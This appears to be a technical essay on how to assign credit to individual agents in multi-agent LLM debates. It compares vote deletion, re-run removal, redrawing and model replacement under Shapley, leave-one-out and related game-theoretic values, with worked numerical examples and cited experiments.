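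On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 87.2% to 90.4%, and Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the answer with the most agreement last. That brought Qwen2.5-3B to 50.0%, below the 54.0% it got from a simple vote.

Later messages had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. In a test on a few selected questions, the researchers listed 40 right answers followed by wrong ones. About 20 wrong answers were enough to change the outcome half the time. Identical agents can therefore have different amounts of influence depending on when their messages appear, which complicates the symmetry axiom.

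When agents speak in turn, an agent's answer is more likely to prevail if it speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) paired one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, using ten combinations of models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. When the two models disagreed beforehand and the team ended up with one of their answers, it was the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

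The two results are compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents had already written their answers, so the order affected only how others read them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the first speaker also affected what everyone else wrote.

### Domination and early agreement

In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) developed measures of how well agents interact, covering how much they revise their views, whether they move toward one another, how evenly they share influence, and whether they converge gradually. They used GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14b and Gemini-1.5-pro in debates about city planning, politics and 100 MMLU-Pro questions.

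To measure domination, the researchers credit an agent whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position, with more credit if a judge model rates the mover's reasoning highly. If p(i) is agent i's share of all this credit in a team of n agents, then

Asymmetry = 1 + Σ p(i) log p(i) / log n

The asymmetry is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when a single agent has all of it. If one of three agents had 75% of the influence and the others 12.5% each, the asymmetry would be 0.33. Political debates averaged about 0.34 with three agents and 0.16 with seven.

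These scores don't show who persuaded whom. If an agent would have changed its mind anyway, any agent whose position it moves toward still gets credit, and results from Hao and colleagues suggest this could happen often. A debate also counts as complete domination if only one agent moves, and toward only one other.

Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by prompting GPT-4o agents to misbehave. The score for evenly shared influence fell by 83% when one agent dominated, and the score for gradual convergence fell by 76% when agents agreed too early. The measures can therefore detect such failures, but the test doesn't show how common they are in ordinary debates.

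On the MMLU-Pro questions where most agents started out wrong, debates with high interaction scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Good interaction may have helped, but easier questions could also produce both better discussions and more corrections. The sample is also small because it includes only questions the initial majority got wrong.

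### When counting votes is enough

Counting final votes captures everything each agent contributed if no agent would have answered differently without the others' messages. That condition is probably close to true for most questions in these benchmarks. All five GPT-4o agents gave the same first answer to 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 97%.

But those questions don't tell the agents apart, because both rules give all five agents equal scores when they vote for the same right answer and keep it. Any difference in scores must come from the disputed questions, where agents also switch most. So a low overall rate of switching doesn't make vote counts a reliable way to rank agents.

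Suppose agent A starts with the right answer, agents B and C start with the same wrong one, and B switches to A's answer after reading A's message. The right answer wins two votes to one. Vote deletion, which drops an agent's answer from the finished debate, gives A and B equal credit, even if B would have stayed wrong without A. If B had been right from the start, the final votes would be the same and equal credit would be reasonable. To tell these cases apart, we need B's first answer and some evidence of what B would have said without A's message.

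## What is removed when the other agents have already read the message?

In the treasure chest debate, the agent that solved the problem got either none or all of the credit, depending on how the agent was removed. At least five experiments could be used to score a debating team without one of its members, agent A.

| Experiment | What stays the same | What the models write again | What it measures |
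|---|---|---|---|
| Vote deletion | Every message and every other final answer | Nothing | Whether the team needed A's vote |
| Message deletion | Everything the other agents wrote, including their replies to A | The output of whoever reads the edited transcript next | Whether A's text adds anything to what the others wrote |
| Re-run removal | The question, the other agents and the rules of the debate | The whole debate | How well the team does without A |
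| Redrawing | A's place in the team, its model and its prompt | A's message and everything that depends on it | Whether this message was better than A's usual ones |
| Model replacement | A's role, prompt and tools | The whole debate | How A's model compares with a particular substitute |

### One debate, two experiments

Suppose agent A answers a question correctly, while B and C give the same wrong answer. B and C then read A's reasoning and switch, so the right answer wins 3–0. Suppose also that B and C would have stayed wrong without A, and that each would have switched after reading A's message even without the other.

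Under vote deletion, all three final answers are right, so every coalition scores 1 except the empty one, which scores 0. Each agent therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/3, the same as if each had solved the problem alone.

Under re-run removal, a coalition scores 1 if it contains A and 0 otherwise. Adding B or C never changes the score, so they are null players. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give A the full point and B and C nothing.

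Suppose instead that A and B both start with the right answer and only C has to switch. If we rerun the debate without A, B convinces C and the team still wins. The team also wins without B or without C, so all three leave-one-out scores are 0. The Shapley value credits whichever of A and B joins the team first, averaged over all joining orders, so A and B each get 1/2 and C gets 0.

| Right at the start | Experiment | Leave-one-out (A, B, C) | Shapley (A, B, C) |
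|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Vote deletion | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A only | Re-run removal | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | Vote deletion | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and B | Re-run removal | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

When only A starts out right, whether A gets more credit than the agents it convinced depends on how agents are removed. Vote deletion makes the three agents interchangeable, so any symmetric rule gives them equal credit, however many coalitions it averages over. When A and B both start out right, the results of re-run removal are enough to show that C was no help, but leave-one-out misses this because A and B are redundant, so the choice of averaging rule matters.

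A leave-one-out score of 0 for agent A is therefore ambiguous unless we know which experiment produced it. Under vote deletion, the score may be 0 only because the other agents had already adopted A's answer. Under re-run removal, they never see A's answer, but a teammate may have had the same one from the start.

Vote deletion can also give an agent less credit for persuading more of the others. In the earlier debate, only A starts out right. If A convinces B but not C, the right answer wins 2–1 and dropping A's vote leaves a tie, so A's leave-one-out score is 1/2. Its Shapley value is 7/12. If A convinces C as well, its leave-one-out score drops to 0 and its Shapley value drops to 1/3.

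There is good reason to use vote deletion only for agents that work separately. Agents that communicate might have answered differently in a different team, so Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, compute Shapley values from finished answers only when agents do not communicate.

### Deleting a message but keeping the replies

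Erasing A's text from a finished debate changes nothing if the only step left is to count the other agents' votes. It matters only if something reads the edited transcript, such as the agents in a further round or a separate model that writes the final answer. In the 3–0 debate, B's and C's replies would still contain the right answer and probably much of A's reasoning, so A would most likely get no credit here either.

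Deleting a message is much easier to interpret when the agents never read one another's work. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents write separate solutions to each problem. Another model, the integrator, read all five and wrote the final answer. The researchers saved the five messages and ran the integrator repeatedly, with and without each one. Since no agent had seen another's work, the four remaining messages were the same as they would have been without the fifth agent.

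One example is an engineering problem about rolling, with a correct answer of 7.00 mm. All five agents gave wrong answers, but one that answered 1.73 had written down a formula that works out to 7.00. With all five messages, the integrator solved the problem in 13 of 40 runs. Without the message containing the formula, it solved it in 0 of 20. Deleting a different wrong message instead raised the success rate to 19 of 20.

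The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are. But it does show that a vote count can miss large effects. All five answers were wrong, so vote deletion would score every coalition 0 and give every agent a credit of 0, even though one message helped a lot and another did a lot of harm.

Deleting a message also shortens the prompt and moves the other messages. To separate these effects from the loss of the message's content, Yang and colleagues took wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful in earlier runs and replaced them with neutral text of the same word count in the same position. Keeping the original messages beat deleting them by 25.5 percentage points and beat replacing them by 20.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the content, although each estimate is uncertain by more than ten points either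 way.

B and C's repetition of A's argument is also a poor substitute for A's original message. Batra and colleagues found that identical text influenced an agent substantially differently when they labelled it as the agent's own earlier writing instead of another agent's. In an edited debate, A's argument remains only in messages B and C wrote. A new reader might give the argument more or less weight than A's version, and B and C would read it as their own.

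Batra and colleagues also tested the effects of answers and reasoning separately. They showed agents the other agents' answers alone, their reasoning with the final answer line removed, or neither. Overall, the reasoning had more influence than the answer alone, though the effects differed between models. So deleting A's stated answer but keeping its reasoning could easily leave most of A's influence intact.

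### Running the debate without the agent

Re-running the debate without an agent avoids the problem of absorbed messages, because the remaining agents never receive that agent's messages. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a simple two-agent version in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To remove the Thinker, they have the Solver answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward alone. This credit is negative when the Solver does better without the Thinker, which happens with some pairs of models.

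The Solver has no matching score, because a team without one gives no final answer. Lu and colleagues describe a common workaround of scoring any team that cannot run as 0. This confuses being needed for the team to run with having useful ideas about the task. An agent that only passes messages along would look indispensable if no other agent could do that job, even if it had no useful ideas. Debates mostly avoid this problem because any agent can answer and vote, so only the empty coalition needs a made-up score.

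Li and colleagues also require that the score without an agent not depend on what that agent wrote in the run. Re-run removal meets this condition, but vote deletion in a debate does not. In the 3–0 debate, A's message led B and C to the right answer, so it also raised the team's score with A's vote deleted. Subtracting that score from the team's result cancels the effect we wanted to measure, which is why A lost credit by convincing a second agent.

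One decision in rerunning the debate without A is where to start. The agents write their first answers separately, so B's and C's cannot depend on A, and we could keep those answers and repeat only the later rounds. Ben-Gal and Tong define removal in roughly this way, holding the remaining agents' outputs from a given stage fixed and running the later stages without the missing agent. This measures what A did in one particular debate, whereas starting from scratch, as Lu and colleagues do, measures how the team usually fares without A.

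The two can differ on a single question. If B is right in half of its first attempts but happened to be wrong in the recorded debate, A may have been essential to that debate but much less important on average. Keeping the first answers should also make the comparison less noisy, because B can't get a luckier start in one version of the debate than in the other.

We also have to decide how many turns to give a team of one. In a full debate, B gets to revise its answer after reading the other agents' messages, but a lone agent has no such messages to read. We could let it answer once, or give it the same number of turns and show it only its own earlier reply. Batra and colleagues use the second option as their control, because it separates the effect of other agents' messages from the effect of extra chances to think. The choice could matter quite a lot, since GPT-4o often changed its answers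 on a second look in Hao and colleagues' experiments. For a team of three, it affects the Shapley values but not the leave-one-out scores, which never use teams of one.

When agents speak in turn, a coalition alone doesn't fully specify what to run, so the debate also needs a rule for speaking order. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same agents can perform differently in a different order. If the first speaker is removed, the second speaks first and writes without having read anyone else's message. Some of the resulting change in accuracy would then come from the new order, even if the missing agent's message had no useful content.

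### Changing the message or the model

Redrawing keeps all the agents in the debate, so it works even in systems that break down when an agent is removed. Ben-Gal and Tong, who call it "retention", define v(S) by keeping the actual messages of the agents in S and averaging over fresh messages from the other agents. The score depends on how the message compares with what the same agent would normally write.

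In the 3–0 debate, suppose each agent independently has a 60% chance of starting out right on this question, and the team ends up right whenever at least one agent starts out right. B and C started out wrong, so if we redraw A's first answer, the team succeeds only in the 60% of cases where A is right again. A's leave-one-out score is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If we redraw B's or C's first answer instead, the team still succeeds because A is still right, so B and C each score 0.

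The Shapley values are about 0.21 for A and −0.07 each for B and C. B and C have negative values because they started with worse answers than they usually give, which would have hurt the team if A had not already been right. The three values add up to 0.064, the gap between this debate's score of 1 and the team's usual success rate of 93.6%.

If A always solved this question, redrawing would give it a leave-one-out score of 0, however much the others relied on it. An agent's redrawing credit averages zero over the messages it might have written, because each message is compared with the average result over those same messages. Redrawing can therefore identify an unusually good message, but not which agent is most useful to have on the team.

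In model replacement, Lu and colleagues swap an agent's underlying model but keep its role, prompt and tool access. In their main experiments, they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. In the 3–0 debate, A's leave-one-out score is 0 if its replacement also solves the problem and 1 if the replacement fails. The result depends on the substitute, and substituting another copy of the same model would make no difference on average. Model replacement therefore seems like the right comparison for someone considering a cheaper model, but a poor one for someone deciding whether the team needs a third agent.

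Lu and colleagues treat a rewritten prompt the same way, and the score measures how much the new prompt changes the team's results. They conclude that each kind of intervention defines a different cooperative game, and in their experiments the pattern of credit for the same agents differed between interventions. An agent can be hard to do without but easy to replace, so it can score highly in one game and near zero in another.

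### Direct and total effects

Causal inference's standard distinction between total and direct effects describes the difference between re-run removal and vote deletion. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients take it and their aspirin use responds as it normally would. Its direct effect is the change in recovery when aspirin use is the same with and without the drug.

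In a debate, A's participation corresponds to the drug and the other agents' final answers to the aspirin. Re-run removal measures A's total effect, because the other agents can answer differently when A is absent. Vote deletion measures a direct effect, because the other agents' answers stay fixed.

Most debates contain both direct and indirect effects. Suppose A convinces B but not C, and the right answer wins 2–1. Without A, B and C would both have been wrong and the team would have scored 0, so A's total effect is 1. Deleting only A's vote leaves a tie worth 1/2, so A's direct effect is 1/2. The remaining 1/2 is A's indirect effect, because changing B's answer turned a certain loss into a tie even without A's vote.

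The same split works for any debate. Writing "vote" and "re-run" for the two ways of scoring the team without A:

v(N) − v_re-run(N without A) = [v(N) − v_vote(N without A)] + [v_vote(N without A) − v_re-run(N without A)]

The left side is A's total effect. The first bracket is the effect of its vote, and the second is the effect of its messages on everyone else's votes. In the 3–0 debate, the first is 0 and the second is 1. If agents never influence one another's answers, the second bracket is 0 on average, so vote deletion gives the same leave-one-out score as a re-run.

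The size of the direct effect depends on which answers we fix for the other agents. Pearl distinguishes a controlled direct effect, which fixes the intermediate factor at some chosen level, from a natural direct effect, which fixes it at the level it would have had without the treatment. Suppose a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, because the drug then helps.

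Majority voting produces the same discrepancy. In the 2–1 debate, vote deletion holds B at the right answer, so A's vote breaks a tie. If we instead hold B and C at the answers they would have given without A, both are wrong and A's vote changes nothing. The direct effect is then 0, and all of A's contribution counts as indirect. The total effect is 1 either way, but there is no unique way to divide it between A's vote and A's messages, because the value of a vote depends on the other votes.

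Pearl notes that natural effects are hard to measure in people, because researchers would need to see the same patient both with and without the treatment. Debates are easier to study because a developer can run the same question many times with A and many times without it. Recounting the votes from the runs with A takes almost no computation, so one extra set of debates is enough to estimate both brackets.

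Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly. In one simulated case, a clinician follows an AI system's advice on treating sepsis, and the treatment fails. Overriding the advice at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. The researchers attribute 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the other 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

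They then use the Shapley value to divide the part that runs through agents. This builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which defines the effect of one agent's action through a chosen subset of other agents. In the 3–0 debate, the method would start with B and C both wrong and A's vote uncounted. If either B or C alone responds to A, the vote is a tie, worth 1/2. If both respond, it is a win, so B and C each transmit half of A's effect. These shares describe how A's message reached the vote and are not credit for solving the problem. B and C can each have a share of 1/2 and still be null players under re-run removal.

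Working out what would have happened in one recorded run also requires stronger assumptions than estimating an average. *Agent-Specific Effects* explains that observed behaviour alone generally doesn't determine these counterfactuals, because different models of the underlying randomness can fit the same data and give different answers. Running many new debates with and without A estimates the average total effect without any such model.

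### Why deletion gives the wrong price for a message

Re-run removal can still be the wrong experiment for measuring the value of one message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines that value as the team's expected score after the message, minus the average expected score over everything the agent might have written at that point. Deleting the message instead compares what the agent wrote with no message.

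Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to write a good message or a weak one. The team succeeds 90% of the time after the good message, 70% after the weak one, and 50% after an empty one. Agent 2 speaks after agent 1 has written its good message, and is also equally likely to write a good message or a weak one. The team then succeeds 92% of the time if agent 2's message is good, 88% if it is weak, and 30% if it is empty.

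| Message | Success rate (%) | Compared with the agent's average (points) | Compared with an empty message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, good | 90 | +10 | +40 |
| Agent 1, weak | 70 | −10 | +20 |
| Agent 2, good | 92 | +2 | +62 |
| Agent 2, weak | 88 | −2 | +58 |

Deletion adds 30 points to each of agent 1's messages and 60 to each of agent 2's. It still ranks each agent's two messages correctly, because both get the same increase. But it gives agent 2's weak message more credit than agent 1's good one, and it makes agent 1's weak message look like a success when the agent would usually have done better.

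Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains where the offset comes from and why collecting more data doesn't remove it. It has two assumptions:

- The agent does not always write the empty message.
- The software builds later prompts by pasting in earlier messages, so that if a prompt contains the agent's message word for word, anyone could read the message back from it.

The proposition compares the prompts a later agent receives when the original agent is present with those it receives when the original agent's message is deleted. It measures the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any event. The distance is 0 if the prompts follow the same distribution and 1 if the two conditions never produce the same prompt. When the message appears word for word in the later prompt, the distance is at least the probability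 that the original agent writes a non-empty message.

The proof uses the set of prompts that contain a non-empty message from the agent. These prompts never occur after deletion, but with the agent present they occur whenever it writes something. The probability of this event therefore differs between the two conditions by at least the stated bound. If the agent always writes something, the distance is 1, and the later agent never sees the same prompt in both conditions.

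A second part of the proposition limits how much this can affect the score:

|offset| ≤ (highest expected score − lowest expected score) × total variation distance

The highest and lowest are taken over the prompts the later agent might receive. The offset is the average expected score with the agent present minus the expected score with an empty message. For agent 1, it is 80 − 50 = 30 points. Running more debates improves the estimates of both scores but doesn't shrink the difference between them.

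A large change in the prompts doesn't guarantee a large offset, because the second inequality only sets a maximum. When A and B both start out right, deleting A's message always changes what C reads, so the distance is 1. But C still reads the right answer from B and the team succeeds either way, so the offset is 0.

Whether the offset is an error depends on what we want to measure. It is an error to include the 30 points in the score of agent 1's weak message. But they correctly measure what agent 1's presence is worth, since the team succeeds 80% of the time with agent 1 and 50% of the time without it. In this example, the offset is agent 1's leave-one-out score. (In a debate with several rounds, this holds only if we delete all of the agent's messages.) So the proposition is an argument against using deletion to judge individual messages, but not against using leave-one-out to score agents.

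Redrawing avoids the offset because it compares each message with others from the same agent. Chen and colleagues do this with message replay, which restores the transcript up to a given message, replaces that message with an alternative, and reruns the rest of the debate. Message replay would recover the +10 and −10 for agent 1, but it would no longer show that the team would lose 30 points without that agent.

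Chen and colleagues measured the offset on 150 maths questions, using three copies of Qwen3-4B that worked in sequence. They deleted the first agent's message and reran the other two. They then looked at the 75 questions where that message most influenced the final answer. On 52 of these, different messages from the first agent led to different success rates. Across those 52 questions, the offset averaged only +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.20. Deleting the message appeared to help on some questions and hurt on others, so the effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

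Some of that 0.20 must be sampling error, because each success rate with the agent present came from only 16 runs, and errors can't cancel when we ignore their sign. The offset was exactly zero on 22 of the other 23 high-influence questions, mostly because the team either always solved the problem or always failed. Chen and colleagues also tried a placeholder that kept the first agent visible but gave the others no useful content. The results were not detectably different from those after deleting the message.

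## Which guarantees keep their meaning when agents influence one another?

The Shapley axioms hold for any value function v, even when agents persuade one another. But they can guarantee less about a debate than their names suggest. Depending on the experiment used to compute v and on details such as who speaks first, an agent that decided the answer can count as a null player, and two copies of the same model may not count as interchangeable.

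### Efficiency divides an average

Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Under re-run removal, v(N) is the team's average result over many debates. If a team gets a question right in 60% of its debates and an empty team scores 0, the agents' Shapley values add up to 0.6. They divide the team's success rate on that question, so their total is the same whether the team was right or wrong in a particular debate.

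In other experiments, the Shapley values add up to different totals. If today's answer was right, the values under vote deletion add up to 1, because vote deletion keeps today's debate. Redrawing compares today's messages with what the agents usually write, so its values add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Model replacement starts from a team with every agent's model swapped, rather than an empty team, so its values add up to the original team's accuracy minus the fully replaced team's accuracy. A score of 0.3 therefore means little on its own, since it is half of the credit under re-run removal and three-quarters under redrawing.

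Random outputs can upset even these totals. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show this for Shapley values of the parts of a prompt, and the same problem arises with agents. For a team of two, the values are:

φ(A) = ½(v(A) − v(∅)) + ½(v(A and B) − v(B))

φ(B) = ½(v(B) − v(∅)) + ½(v(A and B) − v(A))

When we add the two formulas, v(A) and v(B) should cancel. But if we test A alone twice and use 62% in the first formula and 56% in the second, 3 points remain. Naudot and colleagues avoid this by storing each coalition's score and reusing it wherever it appears.

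This makes the total exact, but the shares can still be wrong. If A's true solo accuracy is 58% and the stored figure is 62%, A gets 2 points too many and B gets 2 too few, and the error doesn't show in the total. Running each coalition more often helps. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) notes that the mean of randomly varying Shapley values equals the Shapley value of the mean scores, so the noise averages out.

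### Null players with and without a vote

In a hypothetical team, B and C vote on the answer, while a critic comments on their work but has no vote. B and C both start out wrong and would correct their answers only after reading the critic's comments. Under vote deletion, the critic is a null player because removing it never changes the count. It gets a Shapley value of 0, and B and C get 1/2 each.

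Under re-run removal, a coalition succeeds only if it contains the critic and at least one voter. The critic's Shapley value is 2/3, and the voters, B and C, get 1/6 each. Leave-one-out gives the critic 1 and each voter 0.

B and C now get their Shapley credit only because somebody has to vote. If the critic could vote and knew the answer, B and C would both be null players. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' programming team of a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, only the coder can edit the program, so coalitions without the coder score low or zero. Part of the coder's credit is for this permission, and readers could easily mistake it for credit for good ideas.

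An agent with nothing useful to contribute is also not necessarily a null player under re-run removal. Even if it has no vote and writes only filler, its text lengthens the other agents' prompts, and its presence may change how many attempts they get. For example, if a lone agent answers once but a pair gets a round of revision, adding the filler agent gives the other agent a chance to revise, which can improve or worsen its answer.

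In experiments, neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found a clear difference between deleting a message and replacing it with uninformative filler, so filler alone probably matters little. The extra attempt seems like the bigger problem, and giving every coalition the same number of turns avoids it.

Sampling error also makes the null-player axiom hard to apply in practice. Naudot and colleagues describe the axiom as an "if observed, then guaranteed" property, but a team's measured scores with and without an agent rarely match exactly. If a team is right 60% of the time with or without some agent, and we estimate each rate from 100 independent runs, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An agent that does nothing could then easily get a leave-one-out score of 5 points.

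The converse of the axiom doesn't hold either. An agent can have a Shapley value of 0 because the help it gives some coalitions cancels out the harm it does to others.

### Copies of a model are not always interchangeable

The symmetry axiom requires equal Shapley values for agents that have the same effect on every coalition. Two copies of one model may not have the same effect if they speak in turn, since Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that speaking first gives an agent more influence. Copies in different positions can therefore have different Shapley values without violating the axiom.

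This is reasonable if the speaking order is a permanent part of the system and we want to score the agents as they are. If we want to compare the models themselves, we can shuffle the speaking order and the order in which messages appear in the prompts each time we run a coalition. The score v(S) is then an average over orders, and copies of the same model are interchangeable because swapping them only relabels the orders.

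Five agents can form 326 ordered coalitions, counting the empty one, compared with 32 unordered ones. Using a random order for each run gives the right average without running them all, though differences between orders add noise. But the resulting scores no longer describe a team that always speaks in the same order.

If a team consists entirely of copies of one agent and their positions are randomised, the re-run Shapley values can be calculated without paying to run any smaller teams. Symmetry makes the values equal, and efficiency makes them add up to the full team's score minus the empty team's score. If five copies score 80% together and an empty team scores 0, each gets 16 points.

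Leave-one-out also gives every copy the same score, but that score measures how much accuracy the fifth copy adds. Neither rule can identify a best agent here, because the copies are equally good on average. To tell them apart, we have to measure what each contributed to a particular debate with an experiment such as redrawing.

Equal treatment can also reward duplication. Suppose agents A, B and C answer separately and are all right, but B and C are copies of one model. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 under vote deletion, so the two copies together get 2/3. The Owen value, which Lu and colleagues include in their comparison, sorts agents into groups and averages only over orders in which each group's members arrive together. With B and C in one group and A in another, A gets 1/2 and the copies get 1/4 each. However, agents with identical effects on the team then no longer get identical scores.

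### Additivity works for questions and metrics, but not for rounds

Additivity lets a developer add up credit across metrics as well as questions. Lu and colleagues applied leave-one-out with model replacement to MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system, and measured both diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. Replacing the model behind the safety reviewer lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08, so it would lower the sum of the two scores by 0.09.

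A combined score can also hide a conflict between measures. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. The sum would probably show only an improvement, so the separate scores are worth keeping even though additivity lets us merge them.

Additivity also lets us divide an agent's credit between rounds, but the split depends on when the team's accuracy changed, not on which message changed it. We can write a coalition's final accuracy as its accuracy after the first round plus the change in later rounds. Each part is a value function, so an agent's score is the sum of its scores on the two parts. If A's first message causes B to correct its answer in the second round, the gain appears in the second part, even though a message from the first round caused it.

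To credit the messages themselves, we have to treat each agent-round pair as a separate player and use an experiment that can remove A's first message while keeping its second. Three agents debating for two rounds become six players, with 64 coalitions instead of 8. Some of these coalitions make little sense because they require an agent to revise an answer it never gave.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* describes Faigle and Kern's 1992 remedy, which averages contributions only over orders that respect a set of prerequisites. If three agents send two messages each, and each agent's first message must join before its second, 90 of the 720 orders remain. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) confirms that these averages still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. They don't satisfy ordinary symmetry.

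Losing symmetry can change the credit substantially. If the team succeeds only when it has both of A's messages, the ordinary Shapley value gives each message 1/2. With the restriction, the first message always joins before the second, so the second gets all the credit. The same happens whenever one message is a prerequisite for another and the team needs both. Credit by round would therefore tend to favour later rounds, which is a serious flaw if the important idea usually comes early.

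### Joining orders are not speaking orders

The Shapley value uses joining orders only to average over coalitions, not to model the conversation. When A "joins after B", we subtract the score of B alone from the score of A and B together. Each score comes from a complete debate under the usual rules, and A may speak first in the debate with both agents.

Shapley assumed that coalition scores describe a game well enough. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) restates this as an axiom that the value depends only on the coalition scores, v, and not on any finer structure of the game. Two teams with the same coalition scores must therefore have the same Shapley values, even if one team debates for five rounds and the other never communicates.

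A coalition's accuracy can depend on who speaks first. Jiang and colleagues list the absence of such order dependence among the conditions under which their method must agree with the classical Shapley value. They tested that agreement on three medical agents that worked separately, so the condition held by design. Debates will often violate this condition unless we fix or randomise the speaking order.

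We can also let v depend on the order. Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, extended the Shapley value to such games. The extension measures what an agent adds when it goes last, after the agents that have already joined:

NR(i) = 1/n! × Σ (v(T, then i) − v(T))

The sum runs over all n! orders of the full team, and T is the sequence of agents before i in each order. Unlike in the ordinary Shapley value, agents speak in the order they join.

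*On values for generalized characteristic functions* (Sánchez and Bergantiños, 1997) proposes another version, which inserts the new agent at every possible position and averages the results. *Implementation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak and Rahwan, 2014) explains that this is the same as averaging each coalition's score over all orders and then taking the ordinary Shapley value. Randomising the speaking order in a debate averages the scores in this way.

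Suppose agent A scores 60% alone, agent B scores 50% alone, and together they score 80% when A speaks first and 70% when B speaks first.

| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, with A always first | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shapley, with A always first | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Nowak–Radzik | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Sánchez–Bergantiños | 42.5 | 32.5 | 75 |

Under each order-dependent value, the agents' credits add up to 75%, the team's average score over the two speaking orders. If the real team always puts A first, it scores 80%, and neither value divides that score among the agents.

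The Nowak–Radzik and Sánchez–Bergantiños values can differ much more than this. Michalak and Rahwan consider a game in which the players succeed only if they join in one particular order. With three agents, the average score over all orders is 1/6. The Nowak–Radzik value gives the whole 1/6 to the last agent, while the Sánchez–Bergantiños value gives each agent 1/18. The Nowak–Radzik value credits agents only for what they add as the last speaker, so a planner that helps only when it speaks first gets nothing. The Sánchez–Bergantiños value seems better for most debates.

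When A convinced B and C and the team won 3–0, vote deletion gave each agent a Shapley value of 1/3. If we count only the orders in which A joins before B and C, A gets the full point, so restricting the joining orders might also seem to fix vote deletion. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* gives a similar reason for restricting the orders in data valuation, where one training example may be a copy of another.

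But the restriction assumes that B and C got their answer from A, which is what we wanted the experiment to find out. The fact that A spoke first isn't enough to justify the restriction. If B had been right from the start, the restriction would wrongly take away B's credit.

### When agents read only some of the others

In some debates, agents read only certain teammates' messages. The Myerson value, introduced in 1977, was designed for games where only some players can communicate. Selçuk and Suzuki describe it as the Shapley value of a modified game based on a graph whose links connect players who can communicate. If a coalition splits into groups with no links between them, its score in the modified game is the sum of the groups' separate scores.

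In a standard debate, every agent reads every other agent, so every coalition is connected. The modified game is then the same as the original one, and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. Lu and colleagues ignore the direction of communication when they build the graph. In their graph, every pair of agents is still linked when agents speak in turn and read all earlier messages, so the two values are equal there too.

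The values can differ when agents form a line. Take the team whose members A, B and C scored 40%, 70% and 70% alone and 82% together. Suppose we keep all its coalition scores but link A and C only through B. The modified game then gives A and C a joint score equal to the sum of their individual scores, 40% + 70% = 110%.

| Agent | Shapley value | Myerson value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15.7 | 21.5 |
| B | 33.2 | 21.5 |
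| C | 33.2 | 39.0 |

Adding up separate scores makes sense for profits but not for accuracy. Here it gives A and C an impossible score of 110% without B, so the team looks better off without B, and B loses credit for being the only link between them. A simpler solution is to run A and C without B, let them answer without reading each other, and record how often their vote is right. The communication network then already affects v, so the ordinary Shapley value accounts for it.

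### Do the scores need debates with one or two agents?

The main argument for leave-one-out is that it stays close to the real team, comparing it only with versions missing one agent. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to coalitions of every size. For a team of three, a third of the weight goes to agents working alone, a third to adding an agent to one other, and a third to the leave-one-out comparison. In the team that scores 82%, the solo scores account for (40 + 70 + 70)/3 = 60 of the 82 points of Shapley credit.

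An agent on its own isn't debating, since it has nobody to read or persuade. Two-agent debates can also miss effects that matter in larger ones. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, a second right answer did far more than the first to correct a mistaken agent, but an agent in a team of two has only one teammate to read. What an agent does in small teams could therefore be a poor predictor of what it does in a team of five.

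Ben-Gal and Tong make a related point about training. Of the marginal contributions measured by removing agents, only the leave-one-out score compares the full team, which the developer is trying to improve, with a team missing one agent. The others compare two reduced teams.

The argument is strongest when the team already exists and the developer is deciding whether to change one of its members. If the developer has not yet chosen a team, using only one or two agents may be a realistic option, so the scores of small coalitions are directly relevant.

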